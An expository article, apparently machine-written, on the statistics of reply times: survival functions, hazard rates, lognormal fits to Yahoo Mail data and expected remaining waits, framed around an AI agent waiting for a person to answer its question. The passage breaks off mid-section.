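# Why an unanswered request becomes less likely to be answered soon, and what that means for an agent that waits

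## Reply times and unanswered requests

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task of many steps on someone's behalf. It often needs that person to tell it how to proceed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a case from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which an agent building a daily sales report needs to know which time zone defines a business day. It asks the person who assigned the work and then pauses. The question is pending until the person answers it, or until the agent finds the answer elsewhere and withdraws it.

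The person may be slow for perfectly ordinary reasons, such as a meeting, a night's sleep or another agent with a question of its own. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use Codex, found that nearly 29% of users inside OpenAI had five or more agents running at once at some point in the period it covered. (Outside the company this was rare, and roughly two thirds of users never ran even two at once.)

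The longer an agent waits for a person's reply, the less likely the reply usually is to come in the next hour, and the longer the expected remaining wait. Most replies come quickly and a few come very late, so an hour of silence is evidence that this reply is one of the late ones. This differs from waiting for a train that is ten minutes late, which we expect to arrive soon. The strength of the effect depends on how unevenly reply times are spread.

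### Describing a reply time

The *reply time*, written $T$, is the time from sending a request to receiving its answer. Nobody knows $T$ when the request goes out, so it makes sense to treat it as a random quantity and to ask how probable its different values are. The most convenient description for someone who is waiting is the *survival function*,

$$S(t) = P(T > t),$$

the probability that a request is still unanswered after time $t$. (The name comes from medical statistics, where $t$ is how long a patient has lived.) It starts at 1 when the request goes out and can only fall from there. If $S(t)$ is 0.46 at one hour, then 46 of every 100 requests are still waiting after an hour.

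The median and the mean are common single-number summaries of reply times. The *median* is the time at which $S(t)$ reaches one half, so half of the replies have arrived. The *mean* is the ordinary average, which also equals the area under the survival function, $\int_0^\infty S(t)\,dt$. For reply times, the two can be very far apart. Take five replies that arrive after 2, 10, 47, 160 and 5,566 minutes. The median is 47 minutes. The mean is 1,157 minutes, more than 19 hours, and almost all of it comes from the one reply that took nearly four days. The median is the better guide to what happens to a typical request. The mean matters more if every minute of waiting is equally harmful, because it includes the full length of the longest wait.

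### Three distributions

The *exponential distribution* is the simplest candidate for a waiting time. Its survival function shrinks by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time:

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t},$$

where the rate $\lambda$ is 1 divided by the mean. Its median is always about 69% of its mean, so an exponential wait has no room for the gap in the example above. Modellers often choose it anyway, or something equivalent to it. In the model that Wang and colleagues build, the person is available in each period with a fixed probability, regardless of what happened before. For a lone question this gives the exponential's counterpart in discrete steps.

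The *lognormal distribution* is the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows the bell curve. If $\ln T$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$S(t) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Taking logarithms turns ratios into distances, so on this scale the step from one minute to ten is as large as the step from ten hours to a hundred. A modest spread in the logarithm therefore means an enormous spread in the time itself.

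The *Pareto distribution* has a survival function that falls as a power of $t$:

$$S(t) = \left(\frac{t}{x_m}\right)^{-\alpha} \quad \text{for } t \ge x_m,$$

where $x_m$ is the shortest possible time and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the long values thin out. With $\alpha = 1$, doubling the time halves the share still waiting, and it makes no difference whether the doubling is from one hour to two or from one month to two. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the long values are common enough to make the mean infinite.

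Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if its tail is heavier than that of any exponential. Formally, for every $\lambda > 0$,

$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} \frac{S(t)}{e^{-\lambda t}} = \infty.$$

A heavy-tailed distribution eventually has more very long values than any given exponential, however slowly that exponential falls, and by an arbitrarily large factor. The lognormal and the Pareto are both heavy-tailed. Some people use the term more loosely, to mean the Pareto in particular or any distribution with infinite variance, and Nair and colleagues warn that this causes a good deal of confusion.

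### Reply times in Yahoo Mail

There is a very large body of data on how quickly people answer each other's emails, but there seems to be none of comparable size on how quickly they answer AI agents. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello et al., 2015) used a random sample of 1.3 million pairs of Yahoo Mail users. Each member of a pair had sent the other at least five replies over several months (the exact number is undisclosed). The pairs comprised about 2 million people, all of whom had opted in to such studies, and they exchanged 187 million emails.

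Because the records did not show directly which email answered which, Kooti and colleagues grouped each pair's emails by subject line, ordered them by time, and measured the delay between one person's message and the other's reply. If the sender had written several times before getting an answer, they measured from the first message. Measuring from the last message instead gave only slightly shorter reply times.

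This is a better basis than some well-known earlier work had. *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (Barabási, 2005) measured reply times in a university's email logs. *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns* (Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral, 2006) pointed out that those logs record only who wrote to whom and when. A "reply time" there is the gap between receiving an email from someone and next writing to them, whether or not the second email answers the first.

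In the Yahoo data, half of the replies came within 47 minutes and over 90% came within a day. The most common reply time was two minutes. But the mean was 1,157 minutes, about 25 times the median, and the standard deviation (a measure of how far values typically lie from the mean) was 19,730 minutes, or nearly 14 days. The standard deviation was therefore 17 times the mean, whereas the two are equal in an exponential distribution.

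### The email fit

These are summary figures, and anyone who wants to know the chance of a reply in, say, the fifth hour needs a full curve. A lognormal has two parameters, so two of the published figures are enough to fix one. Blenn and Van Mieghem (2015), in *Are human interactivity times lognormal?*, give the formula for the mean, $e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$. The median is $e^{\mu}$, since half of a bell curve lies below its centre. With all times in minutes:

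1. Setting the median to 47 gives $\mu = \ln 47 = 3.85$.
2. Dividing the mean by the median leaves $e^{\sigma^2/2} = 1157/47 = 24.6$.
3. Taking logarithms gives $\sigma^2 = 2 \ln 24.6 = 6.41$, and so $\sigma = 2.53$.

The resulting curve is the *email fit*. It matches the median and the mean by construction, so any test of it has to use another figure, such as the share of replies sent within a day. One day is 1,440 minutes, whose logarithm is 7.27. That is $(7.27 - 3.85)/2.53 = 1.35$ standard deviations above the centre, and 91% of a bell curve lies below that point. The observed share was "more than 90%", which agrees with the fit.

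To predict reply times, Kooti and colleagues split the replies into three nearly equal groups, with boundaries at 15 and 164 minutes. The table uses these figures for a second test, comparing them with the email fit and with an exponential distribution that has the same median.

| Time since sending | Still unanswered, observed | Email fit | Exponential with median 47 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 66.5% | 67% | 80% |
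| 47 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 164 minutes | 33.4% | 31% | 9% |
| 1 day | under 10% | 9% | less than one in a billion |

The email fit is within about two percentage points at both boundaries. The exponential is already badly wrong by the third hour, and it predicts almost no replies after the first day, when almost a tenth are still to come. Matching the exponential to the mean instead does not help, because its median would then be 802 minutes, over 13 hours.

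A Pareto curve can match both the median and the mean only if the shortest possible reply time is about 24 minutes, but a third of the replies arrived within 15 minutes. A Pareto could still describe the late replies alone, and researchers disagree about whether it or the lognormal describes the tail better. The lognormal has the practical advantage of covering quick and slow replies with one formula.

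The value of $\sigma$ is also in line with other email data. Blenn and Van Mieghem list values of about 2 and 2.1 from studies of how long people take to forward emails, and they fitted 3.24 to the gaps between emails that Enron employees sent. These quantities differ from reply times, so the comparison is rough.

The lognormal fit fails for the first few minutes. Its peak is at $e^{\mu - \sigma^2}$, which here is $e^{3.85 - 6.41} = 0.08$ minutes, or about five seconds, but the observed peak was at two minutes. A five-second peak is also physically implausible. Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral (2005), in their *Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, noted that intervals shorter than this are too short for a person to write and send two emails in a row, let alone read one and answer it. The error involves few replies, though. Under the fit, about 0.6% of replies arrive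 within five seconds and 6% within the first minute. By the fifteenth minute the curve and the data agree closely, so the false peak matters little to a person or an agent who has already waited that long.

The fitted curve may also be unreliable for the longest waits. The email fit implies a standard deviation of about 28,500 minutes, well above the observed 19,730. This may be partly because the emails were from a period of months, so the data could not include replies that took years, while a lognormal curve has no upper limit. Under the fit, only about one reply in 1,100 takes longer than 90 days, but these replies contribute more than a quarter of the mean. Replies that take longer than a day contribute 88% of it. Fitting the curve to the mean and standard deviation, and ignoring the median, would give $\sigma = 2.38$ and a median of 68 minutes. The estimated spread therefore barely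 depends on which figures one matches, but estimates that depend on the rarest and longest waits could easily be off by a large factor.

### What the data leave out

The sample includes only pairs who had each replied to the other at least five times. It is therefore unlikely to include people who rarely answer a given correspondent, or strangers writing for the first time. Replies to an arbitrary request are probably slower than the email fit implies.

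Only answered messages have a reply time, so these figures exclude messages that never got an answer. The email fit is therefore the survival function for requests that eventually get a reply, and it falls towards zero. The curve for all requests would level off at the share that nobody ever answers.

Some of the measured delays may be wrong. Two separate exchanges between the same people under the same subject line counted as one thread, which could turn an unrelated email into a very late "reply". Kooti and colleagues believe such cases are few, but even a few could move the mean and the standard deviation, since both depend heavily on the longest delays. The same paper also gives medians of 24 minutes for men and 28 for women, which cannot combine into an overall median of 47, so those two figures presumably rest on a different selection of emails. The split at 15 and 164 minutes fits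 well with 47, which is some reason to trust it for the pairs in the sample.

The most obvious limitation is that these are emails between acquaintances, not replies to AI agents. A person watching an agent work might settle the time-zone question in ten seconds, but they might also have started the agent at six in the evening so that they could go home. It isn't clear which is more common, so the 47 minutes should not be used as an estimate for agents.

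The shape of the curve is more likely to carry over to agents than its timescale. If people answered every agent request ten times as fast as they answer email, $\mu$ would drop by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ and $\sigma$ would not change. Every statement about the first hour would then hold for the first six minutes. If reply times to agents varied proportionally less than reply times to email, $\sigma$ would be smaller, and silence would carry less information about the remaining wait.

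## The chance of a reply now, given silence so far

Suppose a request has gone unanswered for four hours, and the sender is deciding whether to wait another hour. Under the email fit, 26 of every 100 requests are still waiting after four hours and 23 after five, so about 3 in 100 get their reply during the fifth hour. This request is one of the 26, so its chance of a reply in the next hour is roughly 3 in 26, or 11%.

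Both figures describe the fifth hour, and they answer different questions. The 3% comes from the *density*, written $f(t)$, which is the share of all requests that get their reply around time $t$, per unit of time. It is the speed at which the survival function falls: $f(t) = -dS/dt$. The 11% comes from the *hazard rate*, which divides the density by the share still waiting:

$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{S(t)}.$$

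The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the reply comes now, given that it has not come by time $t$. (The name comes from fields where the event is usually a death or a breakdown. Here the event is welcome, and a high hazard is good news.)

A hazard is a rate, so it can be larger than 1. One minute after sending, the email fit has a hazard of about 3.2 per hour. If it stayed at that level, the average wait would be 1/3.2 of an hour, or about 19 minutes. But an hour after sending, the hazard is down to 0.34 per hour.

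### From the hazard rate back to the survival function

Anyone who knows the hazard rate at every moment can recover the whole survival function. Since $f(t)$ is $-dS/dt$, the definition becomes

$$h(t) = -\frac{1}{S(t)}\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{d}{dt}\ln S(t).$$

Every request is unanswered at the start, so $\ln S(0) = 0$. Adding up both sides from 0 to $t$ then gives

$$S(t) = \exp\!\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right).$$

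The same steps, started at time $t$ instead of zero, give the chance of a reply within the next stretch of length $s$:

$$P(T \le t+s \mid T > t) = 1 - \frac{S(t+s)}{S(t)} = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\int_t^{t+s} h(u)\,du\right).$$

For example, the hazard under the email fit falls from 0.34 per hour after one hour to 0.21 per hour after two. Its total over that hour is 0.26, so a person who has waited an hour has a chance of $1 - e^{-0.26}$, or 23%, of getting a reply in the next one. Using 0.34 as the probability would overstate the chance, mainly because the hazard keeps falling during the hour.

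The table gives the same calculation for longer silences.

| Silence so far | Still unanswered | Answered in the next hour, as a share of all requests | Chance of a reply in the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 54% | 54% |
| 1 hour | 46% | 11% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 26% | 2.8% | 11% |
| 12 hours | 14% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 1 day | 9% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| 1 week | 1.7% | 0.01% | 0.6% |

Between the first hour and the end of the first week, the third column drops by a factor of about 1,000, while the fourth, the chance of a reply to a request that is still waiting, drops by a factor of about 40. The third column falls faster because few requests are left to answer by then.

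These figures do not depend much on how one fits the curve. Matching the mean and standard deviation of the Yahoo data instead of the median and mean gives 48% at the time of sending, 22% after an hour, 3.0% after a day and 0.6% after a week.

### A reply soon and a reply at all

A reply can still come eventually when the hazard is low. The email fit leaves out unanswered requests, so its chance of an eventual reply is 100% after any length of silence, even when the chance of a reply in the next hour is below 1%.

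Both numbers change if some requests are never answered. Suppose that 10% never get a reply and the rest follow the email fit. After a day, 17.9% of all requests are still unanswered, made up of 7.9% that will get a reply later and 10% that never will. The chance that an unanswered request will ever get a reply has therefore dropped from 90% to 44%, and the chance of a reply in the next hour is 1.3% rather than 2.9%.

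The total hazard over all time determines the share of requests that are never answered. If that total is a finite number $H$, the share is $e^{-H}$, so a never-answered share of 10% corresponds to a total hazard of 2.3. If the total is infinite, the survival function falls to zero and every request is eventually answered.

In some settings this share is very large. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) reports that 47% of 6,235 discussions had no accepted answer on the help forum of Galaxy, a software platform for scientific data analysis. For this reason, *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), a study of a social network whose members are AI agents, separately measures whether a comment gets a direct reply and how quickly the reply comes if there is one. A single average would mix up few replies with slow replies.

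### The shapes a hazard can take

The exponential distribution has a constant hazard, because $-\ln S(t) = \lambda t$ has slope $\lambda$ at every moment. It is therefore *memoryless*, meaning that the time already waited doesn't change the distribution of the time still to wait. If email reply times followed this distribution with a median of 47 minutes, the chance of a reply in the next hour would be 59% both on sending and after a week of silence.

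The *Weibull distribution* generalises this by raising time to a power $k$, known as the shape parameter:

$$S(t) = e^{-\beta t^k}, \qquad h(t) = k\beta t^{k-1}.$$

When $k = 1$, the distribution is exponential. When $k$ is greater than 1, the hazard rises with time, and with $k = 2$ it doubles whenever the time waited doubles. Waiting for a restaurant table is roughly like this, because the other diners have to finish eventually. When $k$ is less than 1, the hazard falls, and with $k = 1/2$ it halves whenever the time waited quadruples.

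For the Pareto distribution, $-\ln S(t) = \alpha \ln(t/x_m)$, whose slope is

$$h(t) = \frac{\alpha}{t}.$$

Here the hazard halves each time the wait doubles. With $\alpha = 1$ and $t$ in hours, the chance of a reply in the next hour is $1/(t+1)$, which is 50% after an hour, 4% after a day and 0.6% after a week. Before the shortest possible reply time $x_m$, the hazard is zero.

The lognormal is the only one of these four whose hazard changes direction. With $z = (\ln t - \mu)/\sigma$ and $\varphi$ for the height of the standard bell curve,

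$$h(t) = \frac{\varphi(z)}{\sigma t\,[1 - \Phi(z)]}.$$

The lognormal hazard rate starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. When $t$ is large, it is close to $(\ln t - \mu)/(\sigma^2 t)$, which falls slightly more slowly than the Pareto's $\alpha/t$.

The timing of the peak depends heavily on $\sigma$. For the email fit, with $\sigma = 2.53$, the peak comes about five seconds after sending, so in practice the hazard falls the whole time. With the same median of 47 minutes, the peak would come after 29 minutes if $\sigma$ were 1, and after 83 minutes if $\sigma$ were 0.5, when most of the replies would already be in. So a lognormal reply time does not by itself make silence a bad sign. If reply times varied little, the chance of a reply would keep rising until well past the median.

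### Heavy tails and falling hazards

A heavy tail and a falling hazard are different properties, and a distribution can have either one without the other. Nair and colleagues give examples of both cases, and note that some disciplines come close to treating the two properties as the same.

One is the *Burr distribution*, a family that resembles the Pareto at long times but can behave differently at short ones. A member of the family has

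$$S(t) = \frac{1}{(1+t^2)^2}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{4t}{1+t^2}.$$

For large $t$ the survival function is close to $t^{-4}$, a heavy Pareto tail. But the hazard starts at 0, rises to 2 at $t = 1$, then falls to 1.6 at $t = 2$ and 0.4 at $t = 10$. Someone who has waited half a unit of time is more likely to get an immediate reply than at the start, since the hazard has risen from 0 to 1.6.

A distribution can have a falling hazard without being heavy-tailed. For example, the hazard of a mixture of several exponentials falls the whole time towards the rate of the slowest one, but never goes below it, so the mixture's tail is no heavier than that exponential's.

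Whether a distribution is heavy-tailed depends on where its hazard ends up, not on whether the hazard falls along the way. If the hazard converges to a limit, the distribution is heavy-tailed exactly when that limit is zero. The lognormal, for example, is heavy-tailed for every value of $\sigma$, even though for some values its hazard rises for longer than most people would be willing to wait.

Nair and colleagues use email as an example. They argue that a reply is very likely to come quickly, so the hazard should rise at first, and the outlook should become dramatically worse only after a long silence, which they put at a few days. They offer this as intuition, not measurement. The Yahoo data support the initial rise, since the most common reply time was two minutes. While the density of reply times is rising, the hazard must be rising too, because the share still waiting can only shrink.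 But the same data suggest that the hazard starts to fall within minutes, not days.

### Measured hazards

The published shares of replies are evidence of an early turn in the hazard, without assuming a lognormal curve. Dividing $-\ln[S(b)/S(a)]$ by the length of the interval from $a$ to $b$ gives the average hazard over that interval.

| Interval after sending | Average hazard per hour, observed | Email fit |
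|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 minutes | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 15 to 47 minutes | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 47 to 164 minutes | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 164 minutes to 1 day | about 0.06 | 0.06 |

The last observed figure is based on the assumption that just under 10% were still waiting after a day. The hazard falls to a third of its earlier level by the second interval, and by a factor of nearly 30 over the whole day.

A falling density does not by itself show that the hazard falls, since an exponential distribution has a falling density and a constant hazard. In *Probing human response times*, Johansen fitted a density proportional to $1/(t+c)$ to email delays at a university, with $c$ equal to a quarter of an hour. With Johansen's constants, the formula accounts for every reply by about the eleventh day, and the hazard it implies starts to rise after about the fourth. This rise is an artefact of extending the formula beyond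 the data, which covered delays of up to about a week. The formula allows no replies after the eleventh day, so any still outstanding must arrive before then.

Requests that are still open when data collection ends cause a related problem. Leaving them out makes replies look faster than they are, but they have no known reply time to include in an average. *A Methodology for Analyzing Uptake of Software Technologies Among Developers* (2019) faced this problem with issues (reports of bugs and other problems) on the code-hosting site GitHub, some of which never got a response. Like most work of this kind, it used *survival analysis*, which treats an open request's reply time as longer than the time observed so far, by an unknown amount.

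The standard tool is the *Kaplan–Meier estimator*. It goes through the moments at which answers arrived and, at each one, divides the number of answers $d_i$ by the number of requests $n_i$ still under observation and unanswered just before. The estimated survival function is the product

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

Each fraction $d_i/n_i$ is a small increment of hazard. A request that is still open counts in $n_i$ until observation of it ends, so nobody has to guess when its answer would have come. Researchers usually plot the resulting survival curve rather than the hazard, but on a logarithmic vertical axis the steepness of the curve is the hazard. A straight line means a constant hazard, and a curve that flattens out means a falling one.

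*Assessing the Performance of Question-and-Answer Communities Using Survival Analysis* (Ortega, Convertino and colleagues, 2014) applied this method to random samples of 5,000 questions from each of eight question-and-answer sites. A question counted as resolved when the person who asked it accepted an answer. On Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, half of the questions were resolved in a little over half an hour, but about a fifth were still unresolved when the data ended. On AskUbuntu, a site for users of the Ubuntu operating system, half were resolved within about 15 hours, but 31% were still unresolved when the data ended. If the hazard on AskUbuntu had been constant, with the same 15-hour median, fewer than one question in 1,000 would have been open after a week.

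Some of this flattening arises because a question counts as answered only once its asker accepts an answer, and some askers never accept a good one. Ortega and colleagues cite earlier work that found that over 92% of Stack Overflow questions received some answer. The hazard of a first answer therefore falls less steeply than the hazard of an accepted one. It must still fall a great deal, because the median time to a first answer was 11 minutes, and at a constant hazard almost every question would have been answered by the end of the day.

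Ortega and colleagues also estimated how the hazard varies between questions, using a *Cox model*, which assumes that every question's hazard is the same baseline curve multiplied by a fixed factor that depends on the question's features. On Stack Overflow, going from the lower to the upper quartile of question length multiplied the hazard by 0.74. The same change in the number of people active on the question's topics multiplied it by 1.46. In this model, a long question has a lower chance of being resolved at every moment than a short one, but their hazards rise and fall at the same times. The researchers checked this assumption and found no clear departures from it.

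The Galaxy forum has a similar pattern over a longer period. Among discussions with an accepted answer, the median time to that answer was 1.13 days and the mean was 65 days. An exponential distribution with that mean would have a median of 45 days.

### Nights and weekends

The hazard for a single request is less smooth than any of these curves. A question sent at 11 p.m. has almost no chance of a reply at 3 a.m. and a good chance at 9 a.m., although the silence is six hours longer by then. Kooti and colleagues found that emails received at night got considerably slower replies than those received during working hours, and that weekend emails got slower replies than workday emails. Something similar may apply to *pull requests* (proposed changes to a project's code). *Predicting the First Response Latency of Maintainers and Contributors in Pull Requests* (2023) reports that, in 20 large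 GitHub projects, contributors tended to answer the maintainers' first response faster if it had arrived earlier in the week.

The pooled Yahoo curve hides most of this because it combines emails sent at all hours. Night begins about ten hours into the wait for a message sent at noon, but after only one or two hours for one sent at 9 p.m., so the dips fall at different points and largely average out. The 5% chance after twelve hours of silence is therefore an average over people who are at their desks and people who are asleep, and a sender who knows which applies should not use it.

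The daily pattern doesn't cancel out completely if most messages come from people with the same working day. In *Dialog in e-Mail Traffic*, Eckmann, Moses and Sergi found a weak second peak in reply delays at 16 to 24 hours in 83 days of email within a university. They attributed it to the 16 hours or so between leaving work and coming back. Johansen, working with the same data, placed the irregularity at 10 to 16 hours and attributed it to messages sent just before people go home. When the density of delays rises, the hazard rises too, so at this university the chance of a reply briefly went up again the next morning.

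*Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns* also found two groups of delays in these records, one centred on about an hour and a smaller one on about two days. A combination of two lognormal distributions fit the delays better than a single one. The logs do not show which messages are replies, so some delays in the second group could come from people starting a new conversation.

### Counting in working hours

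Eckmann and colleagues then measured the delays again in messages instead of hours, counting every message that anyone in the network sent between an email and its answer. This count rises quickly on a busy morning and barely rises at night. With delays measured this way, the second peak disappeared. *Hidden scaling patterns and universality in written communication* (2013) counts only the messages that the recipient sends to anyone before replying.

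When delays were measured on the network's clock, the density still showed a broad decline, roughly in proportion to 1 over the delay. Nights and weekends seem to account for the bumps, but a long tail remains after removing them, so the falling hazard does not seem to be just their side effect.

Most waiters do not have access to everyone's email traffic, but they can count working hours. Let $w(t)$ be the number of working hours that have passed since the request went out, and let $g(w)$ be the hazard per working hour. Then

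$$h(t) = \begin{cases} g(w(t)) & \text{during working hours,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For a person who works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday, the table shows the email fit applied first to all elapsed hours and then to working hours only.

| Request sent | Time now | Silence by the clock | Chance in the next hour | Silence in working hours | Chance in the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
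| Tuesday 11 p.m. | Wednesday 9 a.m. | 10 hours | 6% | 0 | 54% |
| Friday 4 p.m. | Friday 5 p.m. | 1 hour | 23% | 1 hour | 0% |
| Friday 4 p.m. | Monday 9 a.m. | 65 hours | 1.3% | 1 hour | 23% |
| Monday 9 a.m. | The next Monday, 9 a.m. | 168 hours | 0.6% | 40 hours | 1.9% |

For the first three requests, the choice of clock completely changes the estimated chance of a reply. After a full week of silence, the choice matters less, and the chance is low with either clock.

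The working-hours figures are only illustrative, because the email fit uses delays measured in clock time, including nights. A curve fitted to working hours would probably have fewer very long delays and a smaller $\sigma$. People also keep less strictly to office hours than the formula assumes, and many answer email at 10 p.m. Even so, the estimated chance of a reply should fall a lot over a working day of silence and hardly at all overnight.

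### Return dates and deadlines

If an out-of-office message gives Thursday as the return date, the chance of a reply at any given moment is close to zero until Thursday and then jumps. Silence on Wednesday is no evidence that the person is slow, and each day that passes brings the likely reply a day closer. On Thursday, though, the request may be less likely to get a reply than a new request would be on an ordinary day, because it will compete with everything else that arrived during the absence. Kooti and colleagues found that people who received more email in a day replied to a smaller fraction of it. Their finding concerns daily load, not holidays, but a returning traveller's inbox is presumably an extreme case.

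Deadlines raise the hazard differently, by giving people a reason to finish by a certain date. Chetty, Saez and Sandor ran an experiment with 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*. *Determinants of prosocial behaviour* (2021) explains that they randomly assigned each referee to a six-week deadline, a four-week deadline, a four-week deadline with $100 for meeting it, or a group whose turnaround times would be made public. According to *It takes a researcher 3-5 hours to review a manuscript* (2021), nearly half of all the referees in the cash group sent their report between the reminder email and the deadline. Some had already sent theirs before the reminder, so the chance that a report still outstanding then would arrive by the deadline must have been higher.

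Hartonen and Alava (2013), in *How important tasks are performed*, found a milder version of this at two physics journals that send automatic reminders, after 21 days at one and 28 at the other. In their model, a referee starts on the paper at a random time between the assignment and the reminder date. The referee then switches between the review and other work in tasks of about 15 minutes, each with roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the report.

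The model implies that the hazard rises until the reminder. With a reminder after 28 days and exactly 1 chance in 1,000 per task, the hazard is 1.9% per day after one week, 3.4% after two, 5.4% after three and 9.6% on the day of the reminder. It is constant from then on, because every referee has started and each further task is as likely as the last to finish the job. Hartonen and Alava built the reminder date into the model, so its good fit is weak evidence that referees wait in this way. When they instead estimated the date from the data, the best-fitting values were close to the real ones, which is somewhat stronger evidence.

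In the refereeing data, the day of the week on which a referee received the paper made no visible difference, presumably because reviews take long enough that every referee goes through several weekends. For revised versions of a paper, which the referee has usually read before, Hartonen and Alava dropped the delayed start and found that an exponential described the waiting times, so an editor waiting for one of those reports learns almost nothing from the silence.

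## How long the remaining wait is expected to be

The hazard rate gives the chance of a reply in the next short stretch of time. People who have to plan around a reply usually want to know how much longer it will take, for example after four hours without an answer.

The *mean residual life*, or expected further wait, is the average answer over all requests that have been silent for that long:

$$m(t) = E[T - t \mid T > t] = \frac{\int_t^\infty S(u)\,du}{S(t)}.$$

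The integral is the area under the survival function to the right of $t$. Dividing by $S(t)$ averages it over the requests still waiting at $t$. When the request goes out, the integral is the whole area under the curve, so $m(0)$ is the ordinary mean reply time, 19 hours under the email fit. After four hours of silence, $m$ is 68 hours.

### How silence changes the estimate

Multiplying the definition by $S(t)$ gives $m(t)S(t) = \int_t^\infty S(u)\,du$. The derivative of the right-hand side is $-S(t)$, and the derivative of $S(t)$ is $-h(t)S(t)$, so

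$$m'(t)S(t) - m(t)h(t)S(t) = -S(t),$$

and dividing by $S(t)$ leaves

$$m'(t) = m(t)h(t) - 1.$$

The $-1$ accounts for the passing of time. If silence carried no information, a minute of waiting would leave one minute less to wait. The product $m(t)h(t)$ is the effect of the silence. In a short time $dt$, the reply has a chance $h\,dt$ of arriving, which would cut the expected remaining wait from $m$ to zero. If it doesn't arrive, the cases in which it would have arrived drop out of the average, which raises the expected remaining wait by $mh\,dt$.

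Under the email fit, the expected further wait after an hour of silence is 40 hours and the hazard is 0.34 per hour. Their product is almost 14, so one more minute of silence raises the expected total wait by almost 14 minutes. One of those minutes has already passed, so the expected further wait rises by nearly 13. After a day of silence, one more minute adds about 4 minutes to the expected further wait, and after a week it adds about 2.4.

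A high hazard makes the expected remaining wait grow faster, because silence is more informative when a reply was likely. While the recipient is asleep, the hazard is close to zero, so the expected wait shrinks by about an hour every hour.

### Falling hazards and rising waits

A hazard that falls throughout makes the expected further wait rise throughout. To prove this, write $m$ in terms of the hazard:

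$$m(t) = \int_0^\infty \exp\!\left(-\int_t^{t+s} h(u)\,du\right) ds.$$

The exponential is the chance that a request still open at $t$ stays open for a further time $s$. If the hazard falls, the inner integral is smaller at a later $t$, because it covers a stretch of the same length at a lower hazard, so the chance of staying open is higher. This holds for every $s$, so the outer integral is also larger and $m(t)$ rises. By the same argument, if the hazard rises throughout, $m(t)$ falls throughout. The median further wait changes in the same direction as $m(t)$, because half of the open requests take longer to get a reply when the chance of staying open is higher for every $s$.

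The converse is false. Rearranging the formula for $m'$ gives

$$h(t) = \frac{1 + m'(t)}{m(t)},$$

so the hazard can rise for a while even though $m$ is rising, as long as the slope of $m$ is increasing fast enough. For example, the survival function

$$S(t) = 1 - \frac{t}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}$$

has an expected further wait of $m(t) = \sqrt{1+t^2}$, which rises throughout. Its hazard starts at 1, climbs to 1.30 at $t = 0.58$, and only then begins to fall. Bradley and Gupta, in *Limiting Behaviour of the Mean Residual Life*, cite an older observation that explains how this can happen: the hazard depends only on the present instant, while the mean residual life depends on the whole future. In this example, the chance of an immediate reply improves for a time, but the outlook for everyone who misses it gets worse.

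The expected further wait also falls and then rises when reply times are lognormal. It must fall at first because every lognormal hazard starts at zero, which makes $m' = -1$. With a median of 47 minutes and $\sigma = 1$, it falls from 77 to 72 minutes over the first 11 minutes and then rises, although the hazard keeps rising until the 29th minute. With $\sigma = 0.5$, it falls from 53 to 26 minutes over a little more than an hour and is still under 30 minutes after two hours. For the email fit, with $\sigma = 2.53$, the initial fall lasts only about two milliseconds, so for practical purposes the expected further wait rises from the moment of sending.

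### Formulas for the three distributions

For the exponential distribution, $m(t) = 1/\lambda$ at every $t$. This is the memoryless property again.

For a Pareto distribution with $\alpha > 1$, the integral gives

$$m(t) = \frac{t}{\alpha - 1} \quad \text{for } t \ge x_m.$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the expected further wait is equal to the time already waited, and with $\alpha = 1.5$ it is twice as long. (Growth in exact proportion to the time elapsed is the strict form of the Lindy effect.)

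Wang, Crawford and colleagues (2023), in *reslife*, a software package for calculations of this kind, list formulas for ten distributions. The one for the lognormal is

$$m(t) = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}\;\frac{1 - \Phi\!\left(\dfrac{\ln t - \mu - \sigma^2}{\sigma}\right)}{1 - \Phi\!\left(\dfrac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)} - t.$$

The first factor is the overall mean. The numerator of the fraction is the share of that mean contributed by replies that take longer than $t$, and the denominator is the share of requests that take longer than $t$. After a day of silence, with times in minutes, the email fit gives

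$$m(1440) = 1157 \times \frac{0.881}{0.0882} - 1440 \approx 10{,}100,$$

or 7.0 days.

For an exponential distribution, the expected further wait is 1 divided by the hazard. For email, this formula greatly underestimates the wait because it assumes that the hazard will stay constant, when it will keep falling. After a day of silence, the hazard is about 3% per hour, so the formula gives a further wait of 33 hours, but the true figure is 169 hours. Bradley and Gupta show that the product of the expected further wait and the hazard, $m(t)h(t)$, approaches 1 if the hazard settles at a positive level, but need not do so if the hazard falls to zero. For the Pareto, the product is $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ however long the wait has been, so with $\alpha = 2$ the formula always gives half the true expected wait. For a lognormal, the product does approach 1 eventually, but under the email fit it is still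 3.4 after a week.

### Waits that grow without bound

A rising expected wait may or may not have a ceiling. Nair and colleagues settle which case applies with a theorem about *long-tailed* distributions, those for which

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{S(t+s)}{S(t)} = 1 \quad \text{for every } s > 0.$$

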